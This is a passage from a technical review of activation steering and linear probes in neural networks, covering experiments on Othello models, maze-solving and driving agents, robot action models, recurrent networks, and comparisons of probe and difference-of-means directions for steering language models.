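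These strong results support only part of the theory. A correlation of 0.98 is not hard to reach when probabilities go from near zero to near one, the fitted model is S-shaped, and the held-out strengths lie between strengths used in the fit. Bigelow and colleagues also fitted averages over many prompts. In the derivation, every input shifts by the same amount, but an average can follow a smooth curve even if individual prompts shift by very different amounts. The fit is therefore good evidence for a roughly proportional average response, but little evidence for or against the same-vector assumption.

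They also restricted the main analysis to strengths at which the response was monotone, from −3 to 3 for the three harmful personas and from −1.5 to 1.5 for the two nihilistic ones. Beyond those ranges the regularity broke down, which they attribute to activations leaving the region where the readout is defined. Steering typically worked only at one or a few layers, and in some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct, it had no clear effect. They suggest, among other explanations, that such a model may represent the concept nonlinearly or not at all.

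### Robot actions

The same mathematics applies outside text. Vision-language-action models take camera images and an instruction, such as "put the mug on the plate", and produce robot movements. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* whether an added vector can control a physical quantity, such as how far to the side the robot ends up.

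Their idealised policy chooses a trajectory u with probability proportional to μ(u)·e^(h·S(u)), where μ is a fixed set of preferences, h is the activation, and S(u) is a list of numbers summarising the trajectory. This is a softmax over trajectories instead of tokens. If a linear probe predicts the physical quantity q(u) exactly as v·S(u), where v may depend on the robot's current state, then adding αv to h multiplies the probability of each trajectory by e^(αq(u)) before renormalisation, just as a difference of means multiplies token probabilities by e^(αM(z)). As α rises, the average of q increases at a rate equal to the variance of q, so the average never falls, but the rate changes with α.

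They checked this in a simulation with 671 possible trajectories and an exact probe. The average sideways position was 0.000, 0.134 and 0.255 at α = 0, 4 and 8, which is nearly linear. At larger strengths it levelled off at 0.688, where the policy chose the most extreme trajectories almost every time and little variance remained. This ceiling exists because steering cannot move the average beyond the most extreme trajectory available, and it has nothing to do with normalisation.

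Jeong and colleagues then tested OpenVLA-OFT, a pretrained model, in a simulated task with two mugs. The model does not have the form that the theorem assumes, and its probes are not exact; they leave open how much error the guarantee can tolerate. For each state, they computed a steering direction by following the probe's prediction back through the part of the model that outputs actions. They tested seven quantities in 20 states each, and the quantity increased steadily with α in 138 of the 140 cases. The directions were nearly identical to the gradient calculated from the simulator, and a small enough step along a gradient is certain to produce some increase. The experiment also showed that the increase continued over the whole range of α from −8 to 8, where it came to about 9 to 13 millimetres. Vectors taken from the probe alone had less effect, and some moved the quantity the wrong way.

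They also applied the edit at each of six steps as the robot moved, recomputing the direction each time. After 2.4 seconds the gripper was 20 cm from the white mug at α = −16, 11.8 cm without steering and 9 cm at α = 16. Steering away from the mug changed the distance almost three times as much as steering towards it, perhaps because the robot was already moving towards it.

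## Experiments in small networks whose internal state is known

Judges can rate whether a steered language model sounds joyful or narcissistic, but nobody can say exactly what it should have written. In games and toy tasks, the correct output after an edit is known. If an edit is meant to turn one white disc on a game board black, the rules determine which moves are legal on the altered board, and the experimenter can check whether the edited network predicts those moves. The rules also give the true state for every input, so probes can have as many correct labels as they need. However, these networks are small and do only one thing, so results about them may not carry over to a language model.

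### A network that predicts Othello moves

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A list of past moves therefore shows which squares are occupied, but working out the colours takes some computation.

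Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, with 512 numbers in each activation, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each token is the name of a square, and the network never receives the board or the rules. After training, its most probable next move was illegal in 0.01% of positions, compared with 93.29% for a network with random weights. To check that it had not simply memorised games, they trained another network on data that excluded every game opening on C5, a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was 0.02%.

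Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong about at least 20.4% of squares at every layer, not much better than the 26.7% that a linear probe achieved on a network with random weights. A probe with one hidden layer had an error rate of only 1.7% at the seventh layer. The same kind of probe never got below 25.4% on the random network, so the hidden layer was not reconstructing the board by itself from a record of the moves. The researchers concluded that the trained network represented the board nonlinearly.

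### Changing one square

To test whether the network used this representation, they edited it through the nonlinear probe with the gradient method. Each test case consisted of a partial game, a square and a new state for that square. If the altered board had N legal moves, they took the N moves that the edited network rated most probable. The error was the number of illegal moves on this list plus the number of legal moves missing from it. For example, if there are four legal moves and the network's top four include three of them, the error is 2, because one listed move is illegal and one legal move is missing.

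The test set had 1,000 cases with boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 with boards that it cannot. The edit reduced the average number of errors per case from 2.68 to 0.12 for the reachable boards and from 2.59 to 0.06 for the unreachable ones. Each wrong move on the list displaces a right one and so counts as two errors, which means an average of 0.12 amounts to about 60 wrong moves in 1,000 positions.

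The unreachable boards test the range assumption because no sequence of legal moves could have produced them in training. The network still predicted the right moves, which suggests that it works out legality from the states of individual squares and does not depend on having seen similar boards. But each edit changed only one square, so the result shows that an edit can create a new combination of familiar values. This is a milder test than pushing one value far beyond its usual range.

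Othello also shows why the same-vector assumption needs care. Li and colleagues edited each square of a board in turn and recorded how much the probability of one particular move changed. In the network trained on random games, almost all the squares with a large effect were ones that the move needed in order to be legal. But if the move trapped discs along two lines, altering one line did not rule it out, because the other still made it legal. Turning over the same disc can therefore make a move illegal on one board and make no difference on another. Even an edit that altered the internal board perfectly would change the log-odds of that move by different amounts. The edit could still change the internal board in the same way every time, and the error count tests whether it does.

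### The same network with different labels

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, by Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, re-examined the network Li and colleagues had trained, using the same weights. Its starting point is that the network predicts moves for both players, who follow the same rules. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on which discs belong to the player whose turn it is, not on which discs are black.

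They therefore relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. Black discs are "mine" when black is about to move and "yours" when white is. With these labels, linear probes classified 90.9% of squares correctly at the earliest point tested and 99.6% at the best layer. Otherwise identical probes with the labels "black", "white" and "empty" reached about 75%.

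A small example shows why the nonlinear probe could read a disc's colour. Let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour is then the product mt, where +1 means black. In the plane (m, t), black discs lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white discs lie at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two colours, so a linear probe cannot read the colour, although it can read m perfectly. A probe with a hidden layer can read the colour because it can compute the product.

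The same reasoning explains the 75% figure. About 53% of the squares in the data are empty. A linear probe that recognised all of these and guessed the colour of the rest would be right about 76.5% of the time (53% + 23.5%).

The choice of labels also matters for steering. The two black points average to (0, 0), as do the two white points, so the difference of means between black and white discs would be a vector of roughly zero length. An experimenter who computed it might conclude that the network had no direction for colour. Adding the vector for "mine" makes a disc black on black's turns and white on white's.

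Nanda and colleagues then edited the board by adding a probe's vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty", multiplied by a strength α, to the residual stream at each layer. This takes one addition per layer, whereas the earlier method takes several gradient steps. They counted errors the same way on 1,000 cases and also tried erasing a disc.

| Average error | No edit | Gradient steps through a nonlinear probe | Adding a vector |
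|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erasing a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Adding a fixed vector thus worked at least as well as the nonlinear method. The earlier success with a nonlinear probe had shown that the network used its board representation, but left open whether a linear edit would also work.

The vectors also worked in the second half of the game, where the edits reduced the average error from 1.99 to 0.11 on 1,000 positions. They might have failed there because the network may be using a shortcut that does not need every square. After about 30 moves, it often gets all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the complete board, and an empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move as the game goes on. Subtracting a vector for discs flipped by the last move was less effective, reducing the error only from 1.69 to 0.49, although linear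 probes read this property well.

A representation can look nonlinear, and so seem to violate the direction assumption, because the experimenter has chosen the wrong concept. Nanda and colleagues give a second example. Suppose that a network predicts gravitational forces, which depend on the square of the distance between two objects, and that one neuron's value is the squared distance. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, and the formula for gravity makes the second description more natural. A failed linear probe therefore shows only that one labelling is not linear, and the network may still have a direction that the experimenter could use.

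Taken too far, this argument would make the claim that networks represent concepts linearly very hard to refute, because researchers with enough freedom to redefine a concept could hide the nonlinearity in the labels. The Othello result is less open to this objection because the new labels follow from a symmetry in the rules, and edits along the new directions led the network to produce the right moves on the altered boards.

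### Which layers respond to an edit

Both Othello studies edited several layers in succession, whereas activation addition usually edits fewer. In one example from Li and colleagues, they changed the disc on C4 at the fifth layer, but at the next layer a probe again decoded the old colour. The old colour stopped returning once they repeated the edit at later layers. Editing all five layers from the fourth to the last worked best. Starting earlier disturbed layers that did not yet represent the board reliably, and starting near the end left too few layers to compute the new legal moves.

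Nanda and colleagues also found that the network's predictions changed only if they edited enough layers. They suggest that later layers may still use information that earlier layers wrote into the residual stream before the edit. Another possibility is self-repair, in which later layers compensate for a disturbance, as other researchers have reported in language models.

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, edited activations one layer at a time. They took a position in which the player could choose between two moves, ran the network on the game with the second move, and edited the activation so that a linear probe would decode the board that the first move would have produced. If the edit worked, the logits for the next move should resemble those the network gives after the first move. Averaged over 50 games, the logits showed this resemblance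 mostly when the edit was made in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits at the last two layers had no apparent effect, even though the probe classified about 99.5% of squares correctly there. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the network has finished computing the board state by the middle layers and has already extracted the information it needs from it.

This example shows that a probe can read a concept that edits do not control. A clearer example is a single-layer network that Hazineh and colleagues trained on the same task. It predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could read most of the board from its activations, but editing the board did not change its predictions accordingly. Little more than the unembedding follows the network's only layer, and one matrix can hardly compute which combinations of discs make a move legal, so the network must have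 computed its moves another way. A network with four layers and one attention head per layer responded to edits much as the eight-layer one did, so even a small network can use the board representation.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives a general argument for editing several layers at once. It compares the residual stream to scratch paper that many layers read from and write to. An experimenter can read the board state from the stream at any one point, but may have to correct the stream repeatedly to control that state, because layers keep adding to it. In the 2022 Othello experiments, the unedited activations at earlier moves were another source of old information. Editing one layer had some effect in those experiments, but a weaker one. The 2025 paper suggests that a method that edited every position at a single layer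 might work as well as editing one position at many layers, though nobody had yet devised one.

In activation addition, the size of an edit at the layer where it is applied may therefore be a poor guide to its size at later layers. Partial self-repair only reduces the slope in the Taylor approximation, so the response could still be proportional to the edit. But an edit that brings a probe's reading exactly to a target at layer 5 may leave the reading well short of that target at layer 6. Repeating the edit at every layer solves this problem but makes the test less direct, because the final output no longer shows how the network responds to a single edit.

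### Adding vectors in a maze-solving network

The Othello experiments test whether a vector can set one of a few discrete values. Experiments on a maze-solving network show in more detail what happens when the vector changes sign or grows. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that guides a mouse to a piece of cheese. The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across an image. It receives a picture of the maze and returns a probability for each possible step.

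During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5×5 block at the top right. When the experimenters placed it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right region. They measured this choice at the "decision square", where the paths to the cheese and the corner diverge. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of about 5,200 mazes with such a square.

The cheese vector is the activation for a maze with cheese minus the activation for the same maze without it, with the mouse at its starting square in both. The top-right vector is the activation for a maze altered so that the mouse can reach a point higher up in the top-right corner, minus the activation for the original maze. Mini and colleagues take both vectors from a layer about halfway through the network, where the activation has 32,768 numbers, and add them at every step the mouse takes.

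Across 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector (α = −1) substantially lowered the probability of a step towards the cheese at the decision square, while adding it (α = +1) had no effect. Adding the top-right vector made a step towards the corner more probable, but subtracting it did not make one less probable. Other values of α did not work appreciably better than +1 or −1.

Disturbing the network was not enough to produce these effects. In a forum post that preceded the paper, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the experimenters reported that adding random numbers of about the same size as the cheese vector's entries made the mouse's behaviour somewhat incoherent. Subtracting the cheese vector often produced the same behaviour as removing the cheese from the picture, though in a few mazes the two differed.

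How widely each vector works on other inputs depends on what it represents. The cheese vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese lay within about two squares of its original position. The activations at this layer form 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid that roughly follows the layout of the maze, and in eleven of these channels the high values move with the cheese. Cheese in another place therefore raises different values in the grid, so the same-vector assumption holds for the cheese vector only among mazes with cheese in nearly the same place. The top-right vector concerns a fixed place and worked in a wider range of mazes. In a second post, Turner, one of the paper's co-authors, reports that a vector from one maze attracted the mouse to the corner in another, although vectors from small mazes could produce strange routes in larger ones.

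Editing the channels directly confirms that they help determine where the mouse goes. Mini and colleagues replaced the values in all eleven with values from another maze. The most probable step at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Setting a single value in one channel to +5.5 also often sent the mouse to the matching place in the maze. They measured success by the typical probability of each step along the direct path to the target. In 13×13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 over all targets when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must carry some of the information.

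### What happens with larger and combined vectors

Turner tried the top-right vector at several strengths. In some mazes a larger α attracted the mouse more strongly, and in others it changed little. When α was large enough, the step probabilities stopped making sense, though the mouse could still behave fairly reasonably with ten times the vector added. Turner observed this in individual mazes and did not measure a response curve, so the results show that the response can level off and eventually break down, but not at what strength this typically happens.

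Adding the top-right vector and subtracting the cheese vector at the same time made the mouse ignore the cheese and go to the corner. Turner describes the effects as roughly additive, which he and his colleagues had not expected of a network with so many nonlinear layers and no residual stream from start to end. Mini and colleagues say only that the vectors sometimes avoid interfering with each other. Proportional response predicts something like additivity, because if small edits u and v change the log-odds by ∇ℓ(h)·u and ∇ℓ(h)·v, making both edits changes them by the sum. But additive effects do not show that the response is proportional, since the effects of two vectors that act on separate parts of the network can add up even when the response to each is strongly curved.

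### Why an effect in only one sign counts against proportional response

If the log-odds change by αs(h), reversing the sign of α must reverse the change without altering its size. For example, a vector that lowers the log-odds of a step towards the cheese at α = −1 should raise them by the same amount at α = +1. Both the cheese vector and the top-right vector failed this test.

The scale of measurement could account for some of the apparent nonlinearity in the later layers. Mini and colleagues report probabilities, and a probability already close to 1 can barely rise. This could hide a real increase in the log-odds in mazes where the mouse was going to the cheese anyway, but it cannot explain the missing effect in mazes where the mouse was heading for the corner.

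The result also does not rule out a proportional response at smaller strengths. For example, if the log-odds changed by α − α², the change would be −2 at α = −1 and zero at α = +1, which is the pattern of the cheese vector. At α = −0.1 and α = +0.1 the changes would be −0.11 and +0.09, which a straight line fits well. At a strength of 1, the quadratic term is as large as the linear term. So for a smooth response like this one, an effect for only one sign means that a strength of 1 is too large for the first-order approximation.

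*Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* offers an explanation for why subtracting the cheese vector has a different effect from adding it. Subtracting it may remove the signal that cheese is present at a given place. Adding it would strengthen a signal that is already there, which makes no difference if later layers only detect whether cheese is present. The hypothetical network in the discussion of the range assumption behaves the same way, because its later layers compute min(c, 1).

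Simple algebra points to a related explanation that covers both vectors. Let h₊ be the activation with cheese and h₋ the activation without it. At the starting square, subtracting the cheese vector gives

h₊ − (h₊ − h₋) = h₋

which is exactly what the network computes for a maze without cheese. Adding the vector gives 2h₊ − h₋, which lies beyond both activations and need not correspond to any maze. For the top-right vector it is addition that leads to a natural activation, that of the altered maze, and subtraction that leads beyond the original. Each vector thus worked in the sign that moves the activation from one natural state towards another. Elsewhere in the maze the equalities are only approximate, because the experimenters computed the vectors with the mouse at the start.

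If this is the reason, the range assumption fails, and steering between two observed states should work better than steering past one of them. Two observations don't fully fit this explanation. Large positive multiples of the top-right vector also go past the state observed in the altered maze, yet the mouse still behaved fairly reasonably with some of them. Turner also tested the cheese vector on a related network, trained with cheese in the top-right 6×6 block. Subtracting the vector worked as before, but adding it did increase cheese-seeking in the one maze he reports, so the asymmetry may depend on the particular network.

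### Probe-based edits of a classifier and of driving agents

In the maze experiment, the vectors came from pairs of pictures. Tucker and colleagues instead used probes to let a person supply information that a network lacks. Here too the experimenter knows the true state and can check whether the network acts on it.

Their simplest task was image classification. They trained a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, and it reached about 51% accuracy. They then trained a probe to read from the third layer whether a picture showed an animal or a vehicle, and edited each activation until the probe gave the right answer. With a linear probe, accuracy rose to 53%. The possible gain was limited because knowing that a picture shows an animal does not help a network that mistakes a cat for a dog.

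Accuracy rose further as the number of gradient steps increased from 200 to 400 to 600. Training the probe with dropout, which switches off a random part of the input at each training step, also raised accuracy, to 54%. Dropout addresses the problem of redundant neurons because a probe that cannot rely on any one neuron has to use all those that carry the information. An edit made through the probe is then more likely to reach the neurons that later layers use.

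A two-layer probe did considerably better than a linear one, possibly because "animal" and "vehicle" do not lie along a single direction in this network. Adding a third layer helped less. A nonlinear representation would not be surprising, because each category combines several classes. The best way to make an activation more vehicle-like may differ between ships and trucks, and a nonlinear probe lets the edit differ too. But the comparison held constant the number of steps, not the distance the activations moved, so the two-layer probe may also have produced larger edits. The Othello result is another reason for caution, because a linear probe might have worked well if the classes had been divided differently.

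The driving task is closer to the mazes. A three-layer network controls each simulated car. Its inputs are the car's position and the contents of the eight neighbouring squares, and its output is go or stop. After training, the cars collided less than 1% of the time. Tucker and colleagues then hid all nearby cars from one of two cars approaching a junction, and 14% of trials ended in a collision. They prevented collisions by using a three-layer probe to write the missing car into the activations, with 50 gradient steps at every moment of the drive. Dropout made no significant difference at rates up to 0.8. In a third task, where agents have to find each other on a grid, similar edits helped agents with a defect.

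These experiments show that a network can act on information that an experimenter writes into it, even when its input contradicts that information. They provide weaker evidence about linearity than the Othello study does, because the driving edits used nonlinear probes and there was no comparison with adding a fixed vector.

### Recurrent networks that store position by magnitude

In all these cases a direction was sufficient or at least not ruled out. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás et al., 2024) presents a case in which a direction is not sufficient. A recurrent network reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps everything it will need later in a single vector, which it updates at each step. Csordás and colleagues trained such networks to read a sequence and then repeat it, so the vector has to record which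 token stood at each position. The smallest networks gave each position its own order of magnitude, rather than the separate set of directions one might expect.

As a made-up example, let token A count as +1 and token B as −1, and store a sequence of two tokens as a single number, the first value plus a tenth of the second.

| Sequence | Stored number |
|---|---|
| AA | 1.1 |
| AB | 0.9 |
| BA | −0.9 |
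| BB | −1.1 |

The sign of the stored number gives the first token. Subtracting that token's value leaves 0.1 or −0.1, and the sign of this remainder gives the second. A third token could be stored as 0.01 or −0.01. Csordás and colleagues compare such a representation to an onion, because one has to peel off the outer layer to reach the next.

A linear probe can read the first token but not the second. The second token is B, A, B, A from the lowest number to the highest, so no single threshold separates the As from the Bs. Relabelling the token as "mine" or "yours" would not help, because the two positions share one direction.

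Activation addition still works in this code, but the strength determines which token changes, rather than how much one concept changes, as proportional response assumes. Adding 0.2 changes the second token from B to A whatever the first one is, so the same-vector assumption holds for that edit. Adding 2 changes the first token from B to A. Adding 1 to −0.9 gives 0.1, which does not stand for any sequence. An experimenter who found the right direction and then increased α to get a stronger effect would edit something else.

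To test whether real networks work like this, Csordás and colleagues trained edits that replace a token using one scaling factor learned for its position. These edits succeeded in the smallest networks, and the evidence indicates that those networks had learned only the magnitude-based solution. Larger recurrent networks had linear representations.

The result refutes the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode concepts only as directions. It gives much weaker grounds for doubting edits to large transformers. The small recurrent networks had to store a whole sequence in one vector with few dimensions, whereas a transformer keeps a separate activation for every token and can retrieve earlier ones through attention. Normalisation also removes differences in an activation's overall length, though it preserves the relative sizes of its components,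 which could still encode concepts by magnitude. The larger recurrent networks used directions, which suggests that networks with more dimensions tend to do so, but this is an extrapolation from one task. Experiments on large transformers are needed to determine whether they store some concepts by magnitude, and experiments that look only for directions would probably miss such concepts.

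## Comparisons of directions that predict a concept and directions that change behaviour

An accurate linear probe shows that a weighted sum of a layer's activations can recover information about a concept. Later layers may not use this information, as in the one-layer Othello network. Even if they do, they may use a different direction from the probe's weight vector, because the probe is trained only to separate the activations it receives, and its training doesn't involve the later layers.

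The training data may not determine a probe's weights. A language model's activations have thousands of dimensions, so if an experimenter has only a few hundred labelled examples, some directions are at right angles to every training activation. Adding one of these directions to the weights doesn't change the probe's output on the training data, but it does change the edit made with those weights.

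In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) use "predict/control discrepancy" to mean that the features that predict a behaviour are not the ones that steer it. More data would not remove the discrepancy, because the best classifier and the difference of means usually point in different directions.

### Why the best classifier differs from the difference of means

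Suppose that the activations with a concept and those without it form two Gaussian (bell-shaped) clouds of the same shape. Their means are μ₊ and μ₋, and they share a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number varies within a cloud and how the numbers vary together. The logarithm of the ratio of the two densities at a point x is

½(x − μ₋)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ₋) − ½(x − μ₊)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ₊) = (μ₊ − μ₋)ᵀΣ⁻¹x + constant

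The terms that are quadratic in x cancel because both clouds have the same Σ. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of the concept given x differ from this expression only by a constant. The best possible classifier is therefore a linear probe with weights

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Linear discriminant analysis multiplies the difference between two classes' mean activations by the inverse of their shared covariance matrix. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) proves that logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, finds the same direction if the two classes share a covariance matrix and the data are unlimited. The probe's weights point along the difference of means only in special cases, such as when the activations within each class vary equally in every direction.

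Take activations with two coordinates, each with a variance of 1 within a cloud and a correlation of 0.9 between them. Let the concept raise the first coordinate by 1 and the second by 0.5, so that the difference of means is (1, 0.5). The weights are then

w = (1/0.19) · (1 − 0.9·0.5, 0.5 − 0.9·1) ≈ (2.9, −2.1)

The concept raises the second coordinate, but the probe gives that coordinate a negative weight. Most of the variation in the second coordinate is noise that it shares with the first, so subtracting it removes some of the noise from the first. As a result, when the classes are equally common, the probe is right about 75% of the time, compared with 67% for a classifier that uses the difference of means as its weights. The cosine between the probe direction and the difference of means is only 0.46, where 1 means they coincide and 0 means they are at right angles.

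The probe's negative weight is a problem when its direction is used as an edit. The shortest edit that moves the probe's output from its average without the concept to its average with the concept is about (0.42, −0.30). This edit changes the output by the same amount as adding the difference of means, (1, 0.5), but it lowers the second coordinate, which the concept raises. If later layers respond to the sum of the two coordinates, adding the difference of means increases their response by 1.5, while the probe's edit increases it by about 0.11. If they respond only to the second coordinate, the probe's edit changes their response in the wrong direction.

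However, later layers could compute the same weighted sum as the probe. Both edits would then have the same effect, and the edit along the probe's direction would be less than half as long. The derivation shows that the directions differ, but an experiment is needed to determine which one later layers respond to.

One general argument for the difference of means is that it still describes the same edit when the activations are rescaled. Suppose the network stored the second coordinate at ten times its size and the next layer divided it by ten, so that nothing else changed. The difference of means would become (1, 5), which is the same edit in the new units. The probe's weights would become about (2.9, −0.21), because a larger coordinate needs a smaller weight, and adding them to the activation would now change almost only the first coordinate. The difference of means changes units with the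 activations because it is a displacement between them, while a probe's weights are a rule for reading them. Multiplying the weights by Σ turns them back into a displacement, and in the original example Σw is exactly (1, 0.5).

### Early comparisons on truthfulness

Two studies in 2023 tried both directions as edits. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tested the language model LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They trained a separate linear probe on the output of each attention head, one of the parallel units that make up a layer's attention part. The best probe correctly classified 83.3% of held-out answers as true or false. They then selected the K heads with the most accurate probes and added ασθ to each head's output while the model wrote its answer. Here θ is the direction for that head, σ is the standard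 deviation of its activations along θ, and α sets the size of the shift in standard deviations.

Li and colleagues chose K and α by a sweep, as they had no theoretical argument for particular values. Their score multiplies truthfulness by informativeness, so a model cannot score well by answering "I have no comment" every time. As the strength increased, the score rose and then fell, and they settled on K = 48 and α = 15. A shift of 15 standard deviations is far beyond the usual range of a single head, although the selected heads supply only part of what the model adds to the residual stream.

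To compare the directions fairly, they tuned α separately for each one. They also measured each edit's side effect on ordinary web text as the KL divergence between the model's next-token predictions with and without the edit, which is zero if the predictions don't change.

| Direction | Best α | Truthful × informative | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 30.5% | 0 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2% | 0.02 |
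| Probe weights | 15 | 34.8% | 0.06 |
| Difference of means | 20 | 42.3% | 0.27 |

The difference of means improved the score by 11.8 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for the probe weights, but it also disturbed unrelated text more, with a KL divergence of 0.27 against 0.06. For small edits, KL divergence grows with the square of the edit's strength, so these values suggest that the difference-of-means edit was roughly twice as strong. That would account for much of its advantage but not all of it, although the rule is only a rough guide for edits this large.

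Marks and Tegmark tested whether a direction learned from one kind of statement changes how a model judges another kind. They trained probes on statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" and on comparisons of numbers. Using the directions these probes learned, they then edited the activations of LLaMA-2 models as the models labelled statements about the meanings of Spanish words "TRUE" or "FALSE". They made the edits at the positions and layers where activation patching had shown that information about truth mattered. An effect of 0 means the edit changed nothing, and 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labelled true ones, or labelled true statements "FALSE" as confidently as it labelled false ones.

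In the 13-billion-parameter model, the directions that logistic regression learned from the city statements had an effect of 0.13 on false statements and 0.19 on true ones. The difference-of-means directions had effects of 0.77 and 0.90, although the two kinds of probe were similarly accurate. The gap was much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model. On false statements, the effect was 0.55 for logistic regression and 0.58 for the difference of means. On true statements, logistic regression had the larger effect, 0.99 compared with 0.89.

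These edits differ in length as well as direction. Marks and Tegmark scaled each one to move its own probe's output from the value for the average false statement to the value for the average true one. For logistic regression, this gives the shortest edit that produces that change, and its length is that of the difference of means multiplied by the cosine between the two directions. In the two-coordinate example, it is less than half as long as the difference of means. Some of the large gap in the smaller model may therefore come from weaker edits. The experiment shows that patching along a probe's direction can change the model's behaviour much less than intended even when it changes the probe's output by the full amount, but it does not compare the directions at equal strength.

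Two further results show that accuracy and effect are only loosely connected. Adding "smaller than" statements to the "larger than" training data made probes more accurate on the Spanish statements, but in the 13-billion-parameter model it reduced the effect of the difference of means from 0.71 to 0.26 on false statements and from 0.79 to 0.53 on true ones. Probes trained to separate probable from improbable nonfactual text classified truth poorly overall, but their difference of means had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 in the same model. These effects may be due to the strong correlation between truth and probability in the Spanish statements.

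Bhalla and colleagues compared probe weights with a wider range of alternatives, on four models from GPT-2-small to Llama3-8b and 210 open-ended prompts. One alternative was the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to an intermediate activation to get a score for each token. They edited activations by raising one token's score and mapping the result back to an activation with a pseudoinverse. This generally succeeded more often on simple topics than probes, steering vectors or the other methods when the edits moved the activation equally far. They suggest that probes and steering vectors pick up accidental correlations in their training data. The logit lens takes its directions from the unembedding and needs no labelled examples, but it can only express concepts that correspond to tokens. Asking for the topic in the prompt worked better than any of the edits.

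### Directions between the probe and the difference of means

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, address the unequal side effects of the earlier comparisons. They also test intermediate directions, which they define by the formula

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

I is the identity matrix, and they rescale every direction to length one. A small λ takes full account of the covariance, while a very large λ gives the difference of means. They express λ in units of τ, the average variance per coordinate. In the two-coordinate example, τ is 1, and λ = τ gives a direction proportional to (1.55, 0.10). This direction has a cosine of 0.92 with the difference of means, and adding it leaves the second coordinate almost unchanged.

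The experiments on this family of directions used instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, mainly at one layer just before the middle. The truthfulness data came from TruthfulQA and the sentiment data from Yelp reviews. For truthfulness, the steering effect was the increase in the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, it was the increase in the log-odds of positive words relative to negative ones. To make the comparison fair, the strength of each direction was set to produce the same KL divergence on neutral sentences.

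They measure probing by AUROC, the chance that a random example with the concept has a higher reading than a random one without it. The AUROC was highest, at 0.96 to 0.98, near λ = τ and fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the difference of means. Steering worked best with λ between 10τ and 316τ. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering directions were closer to the difference of means than the best probes were. The same held in 59 of 60 combinations when they varied the layer.

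This matters more for some concepts than for others. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had only 21% to 64% of the effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means (0.99 to 1.11 times its effect), and intermediate directions did 27% to 56% better.

The sentiment result depended largely on the probe and the steering prompt using different texts. The probe used up to 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt contained only its first 24 words and the phrase "Overall, the experience was". When both used the same short text, the direction at λ = τ had 22% to 54% of the effect of the difference of means, and intermediate directions kept their advantage only in Qwen. A similar control for truthfulness produced an exception in Gemma, where the direction at λ = τ steered 1.3 times as strongly as the difference of means.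 This was mainly because removing an instruction from the prompt had cut the effect of the difference of means by two thirds. Even in this case, the best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than the best probe was.

A first-order approximation explains most of the pattern. It assumes that only the part of an edit that lies along the difference of means changes the behaviour, so an edit's effect is proportional to its strength times its cosine with the difference of means. Near the probe end of the family, the cosines were 0.25 to 0.46, and the limit on side effects allowed edits only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as with the difference of means. Most of such an edit disturbs the language model without moving it towards the concept. Across the family, the predicted and measured effects had correlations of 0.91 to 1.00, but the approximation underestimated the effect of the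 probe direction in Gemma. For truthfulness, it predicted a third of the effect of the difference of means, while the measured effect was 64%.

The third concept, "unknown", applies to questions for which a model gave no correct answer in six attempts. Steering towards it makes the model say "I don't know" more often. On questions where the model's wrong answers varied across attempts, the difference of means raised the abstention rate by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in Llama, Qwen and Gemma. The probe raised it by 32, 28 and 18 points, so it steered about as well in Qwen and Gemma. The procedure that selected these probes sometimes chose a λ as high as 32τ, which may have made them unusually similar to the difference of means.

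Sadeghi and Becker also used linear maps to transfer directions between models. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's advantage over chance, and transferred differences of means kept 44% to 93% of the target's steering effect. The two ranges measure different things, and some of the loss may come from the maps.

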